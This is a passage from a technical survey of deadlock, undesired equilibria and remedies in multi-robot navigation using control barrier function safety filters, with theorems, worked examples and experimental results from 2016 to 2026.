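where $\Delta p_{ij} = p_i - p_j$, $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_j$ are the robots' maximum accelerations and $c_{ij}$ is the speed at which they are closing in. The square root is the highest closing speed from which the two can still brake in time. If each can brake at half a metre per second squared and they have two metres to spare, it comes to two metres per second. The robot with the stronger acceleration limit gets a proportionally larger part of the shared constraint.

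In a dense crowd, the constraints may rule out every command, as can happen with ORCA. For this case, Wang and colleagues designed a stricter safety function that ensures a robot can always brake to a halt without a collision and then stay where it is. This restores the safety guarantee because a stationary robot is safe. In a simulated encounter between two robots, however, the stricter filter changed the nominal commands for longer, 5.4 seconds in total compared with 4.5 seconds for the standard one.

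### What the first tests showed

To test the filter, Wang and colleagues chose nominal controllers that would make the robots collide. They placed 20 simulated robots on a circle and sent each one to the opposite side, so they all headed for the centre. When a central computer ran the filter, every robot got across without a collision. When each robot ran its own filter, they all got across too, but they moved much more slowly near each other. The last snapshot of the decentralised run is from time step 5,000, compared with 1,000 for the centralised run. But the decentralised version needed far less computation, taking about 8 milliseconds per update with 100 robots, compared with 238 for the central computer.

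The team also ran the decentralised filter on eight small wheeled research robots (Khepera IIIs) that had to swap places in a confined area. All eight reached their new positions within about 15 seconds, so these filters do not always cause deadlock when robots crowd together.

But in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016), the same three researchers wrote that robots with conflicting objectives sometimes deadlocked, and they left the problem for future work. The 2017 paper attributes the deadlock to the filters' reliance on local information, with no central coordinator to decide which robot should go first.

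Wang and colleagues count a robot as deadlocked if it is stationary and its filtered command is zero but its nominal command is not. They distinguish three cases by the shape of the set of permitted commands, which is a polygon because each neighbour cuts off a half-plane. In the first case, the zero command lies on an edge of the polygon and one neighbour blocks the robot. In the second, it lies at a corner and two neighbours do. In the third, the polygon has no area, and they have no remedy. For the first two cases, they push all the stuck robots consistently to one side, like a traffic rule. They prove that each robot then gets a non-zero command, but not that it reaches its goal, and they warn that livelock may remain.

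### The head-on theorem

Wang and colleagues had shown that deadlock could happen, but not which starting positions lead to it. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, first worked out what a deadlock looks like for robots that control their acceleration. Their 2022 paper uses the simpler velocity model and also follows the robots from their starting positions into the deadlock. It defines deadlock as

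$$u_i^* = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \hat u_i \ne 0.$$

With the nominal controller above, $\hat u_i \ne 0$ simply means that the robot is not at its goal.

A single robot could meet this definition without being stuck in the everyday sense, for example by standing still for a moment while a neighbour drives past. The researchers therefore concentrate on system deadlock, in which every robot meets the definition at once. Since no robot moves, each filter solves the same problem at the next update as it did at the last and returns the same result, so the robots stay where they are until something disturbs them.

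Their first theorem concerns two robots that face each other on a line. Both goals are on the same line, and each robot's goal lies beyond the other robot's starting position. The theorem states that the filters always bring the two robots into deadlock, whatever their gains. The proof divides the motion into three phases:

1. At first the robots are far apart and both nominal commands are safe. Both robots drive at their nominal speeds, and the distance between them shrinks. This phase has to end, since the robots would otherwise collide.
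2. The filter of one robot begins to limit its speed, while the other robot still drives at its nominal speed. As the distance approaches $D_s$, the speed limit approaches zero, so at some point the limit falls below the second robot's nominal speed as well.
3. Both filters are now active, and each robot moves toward the other at exactly the speed limit.

In the third phase, the distance $D$ between the robots satisfies

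$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -\gamma\,\frac{D^2-D_s^2}{2D}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $2D$ shows that $D^2-D_s^2$ shrinks at a rate proportional to itself. If the third phase starts at time $t_2$, the solution is

$$D(t) = \sqrt{D_s^2 + \left(D(t_2)^2-D_s^2\right)e^{-\gamma(t-t_2)}}.$$

The distance between the robots approaches $D_s$ and their speeds approach but never reach zero, while both are still short of their goals. Two ORCA robots that meet head-on slow down in the same way, with the time horizon $\tau$ in place of $1/\gamma$.

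### A worked example

Suppose robot 1 starts at 0 and has its goal at 12, while robot 2 starts at 10 and has its goal at $-2$. Distances are in metres and times in seconds. Both gains are 0.1, $\gamma$ is 1 and the margin is 1.

Each robot is 12 metres from its goal at first. Without a filter, that distance shrinks as $12e^{-0.1t}$, so the distance between the robots is

$$D(t) = 24\,e^{-0.1t} - 14.$$

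A filter engages when its robot's nominal speed reaches the speed limit:

$$1.2\,e^{-0.1t} = \frac{D^2-1}{4D}.$$

Substituting $s = e^{-0.1t}$ and $D = 24s-14$ turns this into $460.8s^2-604.8s+195=0$. The applicable root is $s = 0.7428$, which gives $t = 2.97$ and $D = 3.83$. Because the robots have equal gains and equally distant goals, both filters engage at the same time and the second phase does not occur.

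From then on,

$$D(t)^2 - 1 = 13.64\,e^{-(t-2.97)}.$$

The table follows robot 1 until it stops. Robot 2 is always at the mirror-image position about the midpoint, which is at 5.

| Time | Distance between robots | Position of robot 1 | Nominal speed | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 1.20 | 2.48 |
| 2.97 | 3.83 | 3.09 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 3.97 | 2.45 | 3.77 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| 4.97 | 1.69 | 4.16 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
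| 7.97 | 1.04 | 4.48 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| In the limit | 1.00 | 4.50 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Robot 1 comes to rest at 4.5 and robot 2 at 5.5, each 7.5 metres short of its goal. The nominal controllers still command 0.75 metres per second, but the filters cancel all of it. Five seconds after the filters engage, the robots are within five centimetres of their final distance apart.

### Why unequal gains do not help

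Doubling robot 1's gain in the example moves it about 0.6 metres further, but it still gets stuck. Its filter engages after only 0.18 seconds, when the robots are 9.4 metres apart. Robot 2 continues at its nominal speed until about $t = 2.2$, when its filter engages too. From then on, both robots approach at the same speed, because the speed limit does not depend on either gain. They come to rest near 5.1 and 6.1.

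One of the robots would have to move sideways for them to get past each other. The nominal command and the filter's correction both point along the line between the robots, so neither ever produces a sideways velocity. Symmetry leads to the same result, because reflecting the scene across that line leaves both robots and both goals in place. If a robot's quadratic program gave a velocity that veered left, the mirror image of that velocity, which veers right, would also be a solution. But the program has only one solution, so the velocity must lie along the line.

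These robots can get stuck even if their gains and distances to the goal differ, because neither difference makes a robot turn left rather than right. Lehmann and Rabin's philosophers, by contrast, were stuck because they were identical.

This deadlock also differs from the circular wait in the narrow corridor, where the robots had no room to pass. Here the robots have open floor on both sides and could safely sidestep, but the filters have created an undesired equilibrium that extra floor space would not remove.

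### Three robots in a triangle

The second theorem of Grover and colleagues concerns three robots that start at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each robot's goal is straight ahead, beyond the centre, and all three have the same gain and distance to travel. The robots first drive toward the centre at their nominal speeds. Since they all move equally far in each step, they remain at the corners of a shrinking equilateral triangle.

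All the constraints become active at the same moment, two for each robot, one per neighbour. From then on, the side of the triangle follows the same formula as the distance in the head-on case and approaches $D_s$. The robots end up $D_s/\sqrt3$ from the centre, which each of them has to cross. If $D_s$ is one metre, that distance is 58 centimetres.

This theorem is narrower than the head-on one because it assumes equal gains. It does not cover three robots that differ in speed or start from an uneven triangle.

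### A balance of forces

To describe deadlocks without following the robots from the start, Grover, Liu and Sycara examined the optimality conditions of the quadratic program. These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which tell whether a candidate solution is the best permitted one. For this program, they require that

$$u_i^* = \hat u_i + \frac12\sum_{j}\mu_{ij}\,(p_i-p_j), \qquad \mu_{ij}\ge 0.$$

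The numbers $\mu_{ij}$ are Lagrange multipliers, one for each neighbour. A multiplier is zero unless its constraint is active, meaning the robot is moving toward that neighbour exactly as fast as the rule allows. The formula therefore takes the nominal command and adds a push away from each neighbour whose constraint is active.

In a deadlock $u_i^*$ is zero, and inserting the nominal controller gives

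$$k_i\,(p_{d_i}-p_i) + \frac12\sum_j \mu_{ij}\,(p_i-p_j) = 0.$$

Grover and colleagues interpret this as a balance of forces. The first term pulls the robot toward its goal. The other terms push it away from its neighbours, like compressed springs whose stiffness is the multiplier $\mu_{ij}$. In the worked example, the pull on robot 1 is $0.1 \times 7.5 = 0.75$. Its neighbour is one metre away, so the multiplier has to be 1.5 to produce an equal push.

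Khatib's potential field also stopped robots where attraction and repulsion cancelled. But the designer fixed the strength of the repulsion in advance, so a stronger pull toward the goal could move the stopping point closer to the obstacle. With a CBF filter, the repulsion adjusts to match the pull. If someone doubled robot 1's gain after it had stopped, the multiplier would rise from 1.5 to 3 and the robot would not move.

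The balance also restricts where the goals can be. If only one neighbour pushes on a robot, the pull toward the robot's goal has to point straight at that neighbour, so the goal lies directly behind the neighbour. In a two-robot deadlock this applies to both robots, so they and their goals all lie on one line, no matter where the robots started.

A robot blocked by two neighbours can be deadlocked with its goal in any direction within the wedge between them, whereas a two-robot deadlock requires an exact alignment. For three robots that are all $D_s$ apart, the wedge is 60 degrees wide.

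Three robots can also get stuck in a bent chain, in which one robot is at distance $D_s$ from both of the others, but those two are further apart. In Grover et al.'s example, the middle robot's goal lies in the direction of the gap between its neighbours, and the outer robots' goals lie behind the middle robot. The middle robot cannot fit through the gap, and it blocks the other two.

### At the edge of the safe set

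The optimality conditions also determine how far apart the stuck robots are. Each stuck robot has at least one active constraint, because otherwise its filter would pass on the nominal command, which is not zero, and the robot would move. An active constraint holds with equality, which for a stationary robot means $0 = \frac{\gamma}{4}h_{ij}$. The robot is therefore exactly $D_s$ from at least one neighbour, and deadlock happens on the boundary of the safe set, where $h$ is zero.

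The filter seems to have no alternative to stopping because, at the boundary, any movement toward the neighbour would break the rule, and the nominal command points at least partly that way. How close the robots are to touching depends on the margin. If a designer adds half a metre to $D_s$ for comfort, the robots stop half a metre farther apart.

For two robots, the set of deadlocked positions has measure zero. The 2019 paper by Grover and colleagues gives this as the reason random perturbations can free the robots. Measure zero isn't enough to show this, because robots can still converge to such a set. A robot's goal is a single point, for example, and the nominal controller brings the robot there from everywhere. It also matters whether robots near a deadlock move toward it or away from it, which later researchers studied separately.

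### The number of stuck configurations

The number of ways to get stuck grows quickly with the number of robots. Grover and colleagues represent each deadlock as a graph, with a numbered point for each robot and a line between any two robots that are exactly $D_s$ apart. Every robot in a system deadlock must have at least one line. The graph must also fit on a flat floor with every unconnected pair of robots more than $D_s$ apart.

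For $N$ robots there are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair may or may not have a line, so there can be at most $2^{N(N-1)/2}$ graphs. To get a lower bound, the researchers count only open chains and closed rings, both of which always fit on the floor. There are $N!/2$ ways to number the robots in a chain and $(N-1)!/2$ ways to number them in a ring, which for three or more robots add up to

$$\tfrac12\,(N+1)\,(N-1)!$$

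This gives 4 configurations for three robots and 15 for four. For ten robots it gives almost two million.

The same team counted the configurations by computer and found 1 for two robots, 4 for three and 18 for four. The lower bound for four robots misses three of the 18, which are the ways to split the robots into two separate pairs. The computer count leaves out arrangements in which one robot is at distance $D_s$ from three others. The balance of forces permits these too, so the true number for four robots is higher than 18.

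These figures show how hard it is to analyse deadlocks case by case, which is why the theorems stop at three robots. They do not give the probability of a deadlock, because each configuration occurs only if the robots have suitable goals and reach it from where they start. The eight Khepera robots all swapped places successfully, although in principle they could have got stuck in more than 20,000 ways.

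### Deadlock on real robots

Grover, Liu and Sycara tested their results on Khepera IV robots, a later model of the robot that Wang's team had used. These robots run on wheels and cannot slide sideways, unlike the points that represent robots in the theorems.

With two robots, deadlock occurred only if both were perfectly aligned at the start. Sensor noise made this alignment difficult to achieve in the laboratory, so the researchers tested a routine for escaping deadlock by starting the robots in positions treated as already deadlocked. The experiment shows that the routine works, but the researchers did not observe two real robots getting stuck on their own.

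Three Khepera robots got stuck on their own, stopping short of their goals with each at the safety margin from the other two, as in the triangle theorem. Someone had to intervene manually to free them. The bent chain never appeared in simulation or with the real robots. The researchers report this as a demonstration and give no failure rate, so it shows that these filters can deadlock real, noisy machines but not how often.

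Noise broke up the two-robot deadlock but did not prevent the three-robot one, probably because of how the forces balance. A two-robot deadlock requires a robot to be on an exact line, so a slight error in position breaks it. A robot held between two neighbours can be stuck with its goal anywhere in a wide wedge, so a slight error is unlikely to free it.

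## When a standstill attracts: findings from 2020 to 2026

In the laboratory, two robots running Grover's filters deadlocked only when they were perfectly aligned, but three robots got stuck despite sensor noise. How much a proof of deadlock should worry an engineer depends on which case is typical. Ordinary disturbances free robots that get stuck only from exactly symmetrical positions. But noise does not help if the standstill draws in every robot that comes near it, because a robot nudged away comes back.

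### Traps and saddles

A resting point can be a trap, like the one at the flat wall in Khatib's potential field, or a saddle, like the one at the round pillar. A nudge to the side frees the robot from a saddle.

In mathematical terms, a small offset $e$ from a resting point typically changes as

$$\frac{de}{dt} = \lambda e, \qquad e(t) = e(0)\,e^{\lambda t},$$

with a separate rate $\lambda$ for each of several directions. If every $\lambda$ is negative, all nearby paths lead to the resting point, and control theorists call it asymptotically stable. If any is positive, the resting point is unstable, and it is a saddle if others are negative.

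When a CBF filter has stopped a robot at the edge of an obstacle, one of these rates is known in advance to be $\lambda = -\gamma$. This is because, if someone pulls the robot straight back, the nominal controller drives it forward again and the filter lets the safety function $h$ shrink at the rate $\gamma$. Whether the standstill attracts therefore depends on how the robot moves after a shift along the edge. On a flat floor there is only one such direction, so the resting point is either a trap or a saddle, except in borderline cases where the rate along the edge is zero.

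### One robot and one round obstacle

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, showed that a trap can form in a very simple setting. A single robot, whose velocity the controller sets directly, has its goal at $(0,0)$. The only obstacle is a disc of radius 1.5 centred at $(0,3)$. (Distances here are in metres.) The controller measures the remaining error by

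$$V(x,y) = \tfrac12\left(6x^2 + y^2\right),$$

so sideways error counts six times as much as error in the $y$ direction. $V$ is a control Lyapunov function, which means that some command can always reduce it when no obstacle interferes. At every moment, the controller looks for a small command that reduces $V$ and obeys the CBF rule. If it cannot do both, it obeys the rule and lets $V$ stop falling.

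The trap is at $(0,4.5)$, on the side of the obstacle away from the goal. The robot would have to drive through the obstacle to reduce $V$ directly, so it can only slide along the edge. At an angle $\theta$ from the trap, measured around the obstacle's centre, the error is

$$V(\theta) = 6.75\sin^2\theta + \tfrac12\,(3+1.5\cos\theta)^2.$$

The error is 10.13 at the trap and 10.23 ten degrees to either side. The robot would have to increase its error to get around the obstacle, so it slides back. If both weights are 1, the error falls from 10.13 to 10.06 over the same ten degrees, and the robot continues around.

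The difference comes from how sharply two curves bend. The points with the same $V$ as the trap form an ellipse, whose radius of curvature at the trap is 0.75. The obstacle's edge has a radius of 1.5, so it bends less sharply and runs outside the ellipse, where $V$ is higher. With equal weights, the ellipse becomes a circle of radius 4.5. The edge then bends more sharply than the circle and runs inside it, where $V$ is lower. A round pillar did not trap the robot in Khatib's potential field, but the round obstacle does here because the unequal weights make the ellipse bend more sharply at the trap than the obstacle's edge.

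### The stability condition

To turn this comparison into a formula, let $H_V$ and $H_h$ be the matrices of second derivatives of $V$ and $h$. At a resting point on the edge, the slopes of the two functions are parallel, so $\nabla V = c\,\nabla h$ for some positive number $c$. The point attracts if

$$v^\top\left(H_V - c\,H_h\right)v > 0$$

for every direction $v$ along the edge. With $h = \tfrac12\|x-x_c\|^2 - \tfrac12 r^2$, where $x_c$ is the obstacle's centre and $r$ its radius, $c$ is $4.5/1.5 = 3$ at the trap. The expression is then $6-3=3$ for a sideways step of length 1. With equal weights it is $1-3=-2$, so the point is a saddle.

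In their preprint, Reis and colleagues state a stricter condition, which requires the expression to be positive in all directions. Their own example fails this condition because its matrix has the diagonal entries 3 and $-2$, and the $-2$ belongs to the direction straight away from the obstacle. But their proof tests only directions along the edge, since the filter already makes the point attract in the other direction. The printed theorem is still true, because a condition that holds in all directions also holds along the edge, but it does not cover the trap in their example.

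In *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, Reis and Aguiar (2024) state the test only for directions along the edge. They also extend it to more general dynamics and to several obstacles, provided the obstacles do not overlap and the robot's commands can affect $h$ at the resting point.

### How far the trap reaches

In this layout, the point behind the obstacle attracts when the ratio of the sideways weight to the forward weight exceeds $1 + d/r$, where $d$ is the distance from the goal to the obstacle's centre. Here the threshold is 3. For a ratio $w$ above it, the edge has two further resting points, both saddles, at angles given by

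$$\cos\theta = \frac{d/r}{w-1}.$$

For $w=6$ they lie 66 degrees to either side of the trap. A robot on the edge between them slides into the trap, and a robot beyond them gets around the obstacle.

| Weight ratio $w$ | Resting points on the edge | Share of the edge that leads to the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One saddle | None |
| 4 | One trap, two saddles | 27% |
| 6 | One trap, two saddles | 37% |
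| 12 | One trap, two saddles | 44% |

A disturbance would have to move a robot about 1.7 metres along the edge to free it from the trap at $w=6$, and ordinary sensor noise won't do that. Robots that start well clear of the obstacle can get caught too. Reis and colleagues simulated a robot that started at $(4,4)$, and it never reached the goal.

### Counting traps

The controller in this example has no separate nominal part. In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the more common design, in which a filter corrects a nominal controller. They assumed that the nominal controller alone would reach the goal from any starting point, that the goal lies strictly inside the safe set, and that the filter can always satisfy its rule with some margin.

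For a robot that controls its velocity directly, and a filter that weighs corrections equally in all directions, the undesired equilibria are then exactly the places on the edge where the nominal command points straight into the obstacle. This condition does not depend on $\gamma$ or the formula for $h$, so an engineer cannot remove a trap by making the filter more permissive or by describing the same obstacle with a different function. Mestres and colleagues conclude that $\gamma$ affects only how fast the robot settles.

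They prove that a flat floor with one bounded obstacle always has exactly one more saddle than traps, as long as every undesired equilibrium is one or the other. In the proof, the paths that lead into the saddles divide the floor into as many regions as there are saddles, because no other path can cross them. Each region contains exactly one attracting point, which is the goal in one region and a trap in each of the others. The example above fits this count, with two saddles and one trap, or one saddle and no trap if the weights are equal.

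If the safe set is instead a closed room with nothing in it, there are as many traps as saddles, and there may be none at all. But even a convex room can have a trap. In one example, the room is a disc of radius 3.16 centred at $(0,2)$, the goal is at $(0,0)$, and the nominal velocity is

$$u = -(5x-8y,\; 2x-3y).$$

Without walls, this controller reaches the goal from every starting point, but from some it first leaves the disc. At $(3,3)$, on the wall, it commands a velocity of $(9,3)$, which points straight out of the room. That point is a trap, and a saddle lies a short way along the wall.

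Testing the nominal controller in open space may not reveal the problem. Mestres and colleagues study a linear system that has full control of its motion on a plane with a round obstacle. For any two negative rates of change in the error, they show how to build two controllers with those rates, one of which has a trap once the filter is on, while the other has only a saddle. Choosing a different linear controller does not always remove the trap, however. They also construct a system with a curved, non-convex obstacle in which every linear controller that stabilises the goal leaves a trap, though a nonlinear controller might avoid it.

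### Endless circling

A filtered robot can also keep moving without reaching its goal if it enters a limit cycle, a closed loop that the system repeats forever. This amounts to a livelock involving only one agent. Mestres and colleagues prove that a large enough $\gamma$ rules out limit cycles on a plane with finitely many separate obstacles. Every path that stays bounded then ends at the goal or at an undesired equilibrium.

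The proof does not extend to three dimensions, and the paper gives a counterexample. The obstacle is a sphere of radius 1 centred at $(2,0,0)$, and the goal is at the origin. The nominal motion shrinks the robot's distance from the goal along the first axis at a rate of 1 per second and along the other two axes at a rate of 6, while turning the robot around the first axis. On the far side of the sphere, the robot can circle forever on a path of radius 0.92, completing a lap every 6.3 seconds. As with the undesired equilibria, changing $\gamma$ or choosing a different $h$ does not affect this path.

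This cycle does not attract nearby paths, though. Their equations imply that a robot slightly inside the circle spirals into a trap at $(3,0,0)$, while a robot slightly outside it slides around the sphere and reaches the goal. The circle is on the boundary of the region that leads to the trap, like the two saddles in the flat example. It proves that filters can produce limit cycles, but a real robot with noisy sensors would probably not stay on this one.

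### Paths that run away

Some filtered systems move ever further from the goal. Suppose a quantity $x$ changes at the rate $x+y$, the controller decides how fast $y$ changes, and a safety rule requires $y \ge -1$. Once $x$ exceeds 1, the rule prevents the controller from making $y$ negative enough to bring $x$ back to zero, so $x$ grows without limit.

The safety requirement itself is at fault here, so a better filter would not help. Mestres and colleagues prove that every linear system with fewer inputs than state variables has some flat safety limit with this effect. But for obstacles of finite size, they show that, given any bounded set of safe starting points, a large enough $\gamma$ keeps all paths from that set bounded.

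For linear systems with one flat limit, Mestres, Mousavi and Ames (2026), in *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems*, found simple tests. They assume a linear nominal controller that stabilises the goal, which again lies strictly inside the safe set. The tests use the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes the motion while the filter is active. (An eigenvalue plays the part of the rate $\lambda$ above.) In the example, the active filter gives

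$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x+y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -\gamma\,(y+1),$$

and the eigenvalues are 1 and $-\gamma$.

If any eigenvalue is real and positive, some trajectories diverge. If the number of real positive eigenvalues is odd and no eigenvalue is zero, there is also an undesired equilibrium, which in the example is at $(1,-1)$. For a system with a single input, changing the nominal controller's gains or $\gamma$ does not change the outcome of either test.

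The 2026 paper by Mestres and colleagues also gives conditions under which the system, with the filter in place, converges to the goal exponentially from every starting state. All eigenvalues of the active-filter matrix must have negative real parts, and the product of that matrix with the nominal matrix must have no negative real eigenvalues. A simulated mid-size aircraft with a roll-rate limit of 0.4 radians per second met both requirements with a standard controller. The tests leave some systems undecided. If the only growing motions are oscillations, for example, the goal may attract every state or some paths may diverge.

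### Retuning the nominal controller

The region of attraction of a trap is the set of starting points from which the robot ends up in the trap. On a plane, this region has positive area, unlike the set of starting points that lead to a saddle, so a randomly placed robot has a nonzero chance of getting caught.

Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, tried to remove traps by adjusting the nominal controller and the filter together. Their program simulates a robot from 512 random starting points at a time and penalises its squared distance from the goal, both along the way and at the end. It then changes the gains, the weights that the filter gives to corrections in different directions, and $\gamma$, while keeping the nominal controller stable.

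Chen and colleagues tested the program on one velocity-controlled robot in three simulated layouts. In a round room, the initial controller had a trap and a second undesired equilibrium on the wall, and training removed both. With a single round obstacle, training removed a trap, and all simulated paths reached the goal. In a box with five elliptical obstacles, the initial controller had three traps. After training, they still found undesired equilibria, but all were unstable.

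These results show that many traps come from a poor match between the nominal controller and the filter, and that an engineer can often remove them without weakening the safety rule. The results do not prove that every trap is gone, because a small one could lie between the sampled starting points. Training also requires the positions of the obstacles, so a controller tuned for one room may get stuck in another.

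### From one robot to several

All of these theorems and simulations concern a single agent, whereas in the head-on theorem two robots block each other. A short calculation shows that if both robots have the same gains, the position of robot 1 relative to robot 2 changes exactly like that of a single robot avoiding a disc whose radius is the safety margin. The distance $d$ from the disc's centre to the goal is then the distance between the two robots' goals.

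In the worked example of the head-on theorem, the goals are 14 metres apart, the margin is 1 metre and the gains are 0.1. The nominal controllers correct errors equally in all directions, so the standstill is a saddle. A slight misalignment grows at $0.1 \times 14 = 1.4$ per second. Two robots that stop one metre apart and one millimetre out of line end up side by side five to six seconds later. This is why the deadlock is so hard to produce with real robots.

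The result changes if both robots correct sideways errors more strongly than forward ones, as a lane-keeping vehicle does. The pair then returns to its deadlocked alignment after a small disturbance if the ratio of sideways gain to forward gain exceeds $1+d/r$, which is 15 here and 3 if the goals are only two metres apart. Two robots can therefore form a standstill that noise does not break, even with open floor on both sides. The calculation assumes that the robots can move in any direction, which cars cannot do.

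There is less evidence for three or more robots. The triangle theorem does not establish whether the robots also get stuck from slightly uneven positions, although the experiment with three Khepera robots suggests they can.

*Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) uses neural networks to compute control barrier functions (CBFs). In an experiment with several vehicles that had to avoid each other, deadlock occurred with every CBF method tested. A more accurate barrier function evidently does not prevent deadlock by itself, which fits the finding for single robots that the choice of $h$ does not remove an undesired equilibrium. The stopped vehicles may be at a stable equilibrium, or they may only be passing a saddle point very slowly. To find out which, an experimenter would have to push them slightly out of place and see whether they return.

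## Ways to restore progress without giving up safety, 2017 to 2026

The simplest remedy for a standstill is to give the robots a small push, which also shows whether the standstill attracts nearby robots. Other methods plan the escape, change the robots' speeds before they meet, or build the controller so that a standstill cannot last. Each method's guarantee depends on conditions that a real site may not meet.

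### Pushing robots out of a deadlock

A controller can push a stuck robot in a random direction or according to a fixed rule, as with the sideways push that Wang, Ames and Egerstedt added to their filters in 2017. Either kind of push frees robots from a saddle, but only a large push frees them from a trap.

A fixed rule also has to be the same for every robot. Two robots that meet head-on pass each other if both keep right, but if one keeps right and the other keeps left, both move toward the same wall and still block each other.

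Chandra, Zinage and colleagues (2023), in *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, compare random pushes with fixed rules as ways to break deadlocks. Random pushes need no coordinator and work for many robots, but they take robots off their planned paths. Fixed rules perform better, though many do not work for more than three robots.

Grover and colleagues reject pushes because they come with no guarantee. After a push, the filter that caused the deadlock resumes control and may cause another. The push can also break the safety rule, since deadlocked robots are already at the minimum distance the rule allows.

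### A planned escape

Their alternative is a three-phase manoeuvre. In phase 1, the robots run the ordinary CBF filter, and each checks whether its filtered command is close to zero while it is still some way from its goal, which is a sign of deadlock. In phase 2, they stop using the filter and circle around each other until they have swapped places. In phase 3, they use only their nominal controllers.

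For two robots, the phase 2 commands satisfy three requirements. The distance between the robots stays at $D_s$, their midpoint does not move, and the angle $\theta$ of the line between them follows

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -k\,(\theta-\beta),$$

where $\beta$ is the angle at which each robot is on the side of its own goal. The constant distance keeps the pair safe.

The robots in the earlier worked example stopped at 4.5 and 5.5 metres, with goals at 12 and $-2$. They would make half a turn around the point 5 and end up at 5.5 and 4.5. In phase 3, the distance between them is

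$$D(t) = 14 - 13\,e^{-0.1t},$$

which starts at 1 metre and only grows, so they no longer need a filter. Grover and colleagues prove in general that two robots do not deadlock again after the swap and that both reach their goals.

The paper calls the proof for three robots a trivial extension and omits it. The three-robot manoeuvre handles only the triangle, not the bent chain, but it worked on the three Khepera robots that had got stuck on their own.

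Each robot computes its own commands, but all of them must start the manoeuvre together and turn in the same direction. They also need a clear floor, because phase 2 controls only the distances between robots in the group. In the example, the robots' centres trace a circle one metre across, and a wall or a fourth robot inside that circle would invalidate the safety argument.

### Liveness sets for doorways and crossings

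People who reach a doorway together usually avoid deadlock because one of them slows down slightly beforehand. Chandra and colleagues wanted robots to do the same. They call such a situation a social mini-game, defined as a meeting in which at least two robots would collide for some length of time whichever of their preferred paths they took. The meeting does not count if one robot has another preferred path that is free.

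The method rests on a short calculation. Two robots of length $l$ approach a crossing point at the same speed, and each is a distance $d$ away. Robot 1 has to travel $d+l$ to clear the point before robot 2 has travelled $d$. Its speed must therefore exceed robot 2's by a factor of at least

$$\zeta = 1+\frac{l}{d}.$$

The factor is 2 when the robots are one length away, and smaller when they are farther away. The liveness set contains all combinations of speeds in which one robot is at least twice as fast as the other. If the robots' speeds are outside this set, they change to the nearest combination in it without leaving their paths. For example, at 1.0 and 0.9 metres per second, the faster robot accelerates to 1.16 and the slower one drops to 0.58.

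Each robot can work this out from the speeds it observes. If two robots have exactly equal speeds, there are two nearest points to choose from, so the method holds an auction. Each robot bids according to how urgent its task is, and the highest bidder goes first. A central program has to collect the bids, but Chandra and colleagues expect such ties to be rare.

For three robots, speeds in the ratio 1 to ½ to ⅓, found by trial, worked at a doorway. The proof covers only pairs and assumes that robots can change speed instantly. A factor of 2 between their speeds is too small if they react when they are less than a robot's length from the crossing.

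A more basic gap is that the liveness set restricts only the ratio of the robots' speeds. One speed must be at least twice the other, and two robots at rest meet this condition because both speeds are zero. The method can therefore prevent deadlock when robots approach each other symmetrically, but it does not restart robots that have already stopped.

A person cannot be expected to follow the rule, so a robot that meets one makes the whole adjustment itself. A robot slower than the person brakes to half the person's speed, and a faster one tries to reach double. A robot travelling at 1.0 metre per second beside a person at 0.9 would have to reach 1.8. The Clearpath Jackal that the team used with people has a top speed of 1.5, so it could not reach the required ratio by accelerating.

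Chandra and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on small cars, a Jackal robot and a four-legged Spot robot. In one test, the robots started about 1.8 metres from a doorway half a metre wide. They report that robots got through at the same rate as people, and changed speed and path less than with other ways of resolving deadlocks.

### A language model that appoints a leader

*Foundation Models to the Rescue* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to choose one robot as leader when a connected group of robots is stuck. The others follow the leader out of the deadlock.

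Even a poor choice of leader breaks the symmetry, because it makes one robot behave differently from the rest. But the leader's new route must not be a dead end, and every robot must be told which robot is the leader. The method therefore needs a communication link and a model that responds in time, while numbering the forks in the dining philosophers problem requires neither.

### Switching on a detour when the risk is high

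Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, who found the trap behind the round obstacle, also proposed a way to avoid it. Their controller can temporarily rotate the robot's goal to a different place so that the robot drives past the obstacle instead of straight at it. A boundary deadlock requires the pull toward the goal to line up with the push from the obstacle, and a second control barrier function prevents that alignment. But this second function is always on, so robots make detours even when nothing is in their way.

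Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement*, added a switch. Each robot computes a risk $R_i$, which is high when other robots are close and approaching fast, and converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(R_i-c)}},$$

where $c$ sets the level of risk at which the switch turns on and $a$ sets how abruptly it does so. Near 0, the robot heads for its real goal. Near 1, it heads for the rotated one.

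The robots' paths are provably free of deadlock from any start in which the pull and the push are not aligned. For robots that control their velocity directly, the excluded case is an exact head-on meeting. If the robots are aligned when the switch turns on, the optimisation may have no solution, and the robot then stands still while its virtual goal slowly turns. This fallback is sensible, but the theorem does not cover it.

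In exact arithmetic, the switch also never turns off the detour constraint. The formula multiplies the constraint by $s_i$, which can be very small but never exactly zero, and multiplying an inequality by a positive number does not change which values satisfy it. Zhang and colleagues rely on the computer to round very small values to zero.

In a simulation, four robots at the corners of a diamond had to swap places with the robot opposite. With the ordinary filter, they stalled near the centre after about 70 time steps. They reached their goals when the detour was always on, and got there sooner with the switch. In tests with up to 12 robots and ten trials for each layout, robots using the switched version were closer to their goals after 500 steps. Four real robots also swapped places around a fifth that stood still in the middle.

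The risk calculation uses the positions and velocities of all other robots. In the laboratory, a motion-capture system measured the positions and broadcast them over a local network. Each robot made its own decisions, but used information that its own sensors might not have provided.

### A filter that enforces a deadline

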